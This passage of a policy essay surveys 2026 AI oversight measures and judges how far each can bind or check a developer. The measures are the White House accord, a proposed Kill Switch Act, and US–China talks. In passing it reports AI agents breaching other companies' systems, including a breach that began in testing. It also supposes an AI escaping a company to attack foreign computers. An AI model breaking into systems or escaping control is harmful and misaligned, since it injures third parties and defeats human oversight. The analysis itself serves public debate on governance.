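Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of the one-page accord. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints a committee of independent directors to oversee the process. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or standard testing method. A company that disliked its auditor's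 conclusions could hire a different auditor.

The leaders of Amazon and Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord, so Amazon's release of Ergo didn't break even a voluntary promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company has to stop.

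Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Clayton has taken a firmer position than the accord. He told an interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and the force is considering requiring developers to report incidents. But he doesn't want to hold developers back. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that the force only coordinates policy and reports on risks and opportunities. Its report is due after 120 days, at the start of February 2027.

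Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a sponsor from each party and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order would be fined $20 million a day.

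OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before sponsors introduced the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The company must also offer a covered system to others, and the system must have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer could therefore stay outside the law by building the most powerful AI in the world and keeping it for its own use, as a developer preparing a pivotal act would do.

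The bill was still in committee at the end of November, but its chances may improve. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 to 44 and at least 259 House seats in the midterm elections. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had mattered a lot to their vote. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the two parties share power. To override a veto by Trump, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, which would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favor.

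### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments did announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI incidents. Their statements, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

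If an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call over an incident channel might keep China from treating the attack as an act of war. That would reduce one danger that defenders of a halt and of deterrence both worry about. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect anything.

The two presidents met again in China in November. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. On the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

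| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Who checks? | Would it stop a determined developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No, OpenAI decided when to resume | Mostly OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No, it is a promise | METR's staff may be able to | No |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Only through Anthropic's agreement with METR | METR publishes its findings | No, but it could expose one |
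| White House accord | No | Auditors whom each company chooses | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Only to talk | Nobody | No |
| Understanding on military AI | No, it isn't in writing | Nobody | No, it concerns use in war |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, if Congress passes it | Homeland Security | Perhaps, if the developer already sells the system |

### Two readings of the record

An optimist can point out how fast all this happened. In July, almost no voters had heard of an AI agent breaking into another company. By December, two leading companies had interrupted their work, outside evaluators had desks inside one of them, the American and Chinese presidents had discussed AI twice, and candidates had won elections partly because of it. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits that would apply to everyone. None of this required a large disaster. Governments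 often begin with voluntary standards and later turn them into law, and the accord's text allows for that. On this reading, Critch was right about how people would react, and a developer that planned a pivotal act in 2026 would have wrecked a process that had barely begun.

A pessimist can point to the last column of the table. In five months, nobody has acquired the power to stop a developer that wants to continue. The companies that slowed down did so voluntarily, and only for weeks. The one government that could restrain most of the leading companies has said it doesn't want to. Meanwhile, if AI's time horizons double every four months, they have more than doubled since the first breach. Christiano's worry about COVID-19 applies here too, since governments may keep discussing a danger they understand quite well until it is too late.

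The pessimist is more accurate about what the measures can do today, but the optimist is more accurate about where they are heading. Critch in effect predicted that outsiders would pay attention once they saw the danger and would then take over the job of stopping reckless projects. Outsiders have paid attention to a surprising degree, but whether they would stop a reckless project remains untested, because the developers who caused the incidents cooperated.

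Several events in 2027 should make it clearer who is right. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend mandatory reporting in February, or produce another list of voluntary commitments. The new Congress could pass a law covering unreleased models and internal tests, where the breaches began. METR could publish something that Anthropic would rather keep private, and Anthropic's response would show how much METR's access is worth. If the United States and China each let the other verify even a small thing, such as the location of its largest data centers, that would count for more than another joint statement.

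Other countries may also act. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with the European Union, to require independent audits and pre-release safety tests for any AI that companies sell in their markets. Such a rule could bind American and Chinese companies without the consent of either superpower, but it would not affect a project that never meant to sell its AI. More than 30 political leaders have called for an international AI agency, and a summit in Geneva in June 2027 will show whether their governments are willing to make concessions for it.

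How attackers get in once open models match Mythos Preview should show whether defense can be enough. If they mostly use flaws that defenders had found but not yet repaired, faster repairs and a slightly longer head start could solve much of the problem. If they mostly use flaws that defenders had missed, defenders will always need better models than the attackers have, and someone will have to stay ahead to supply them.
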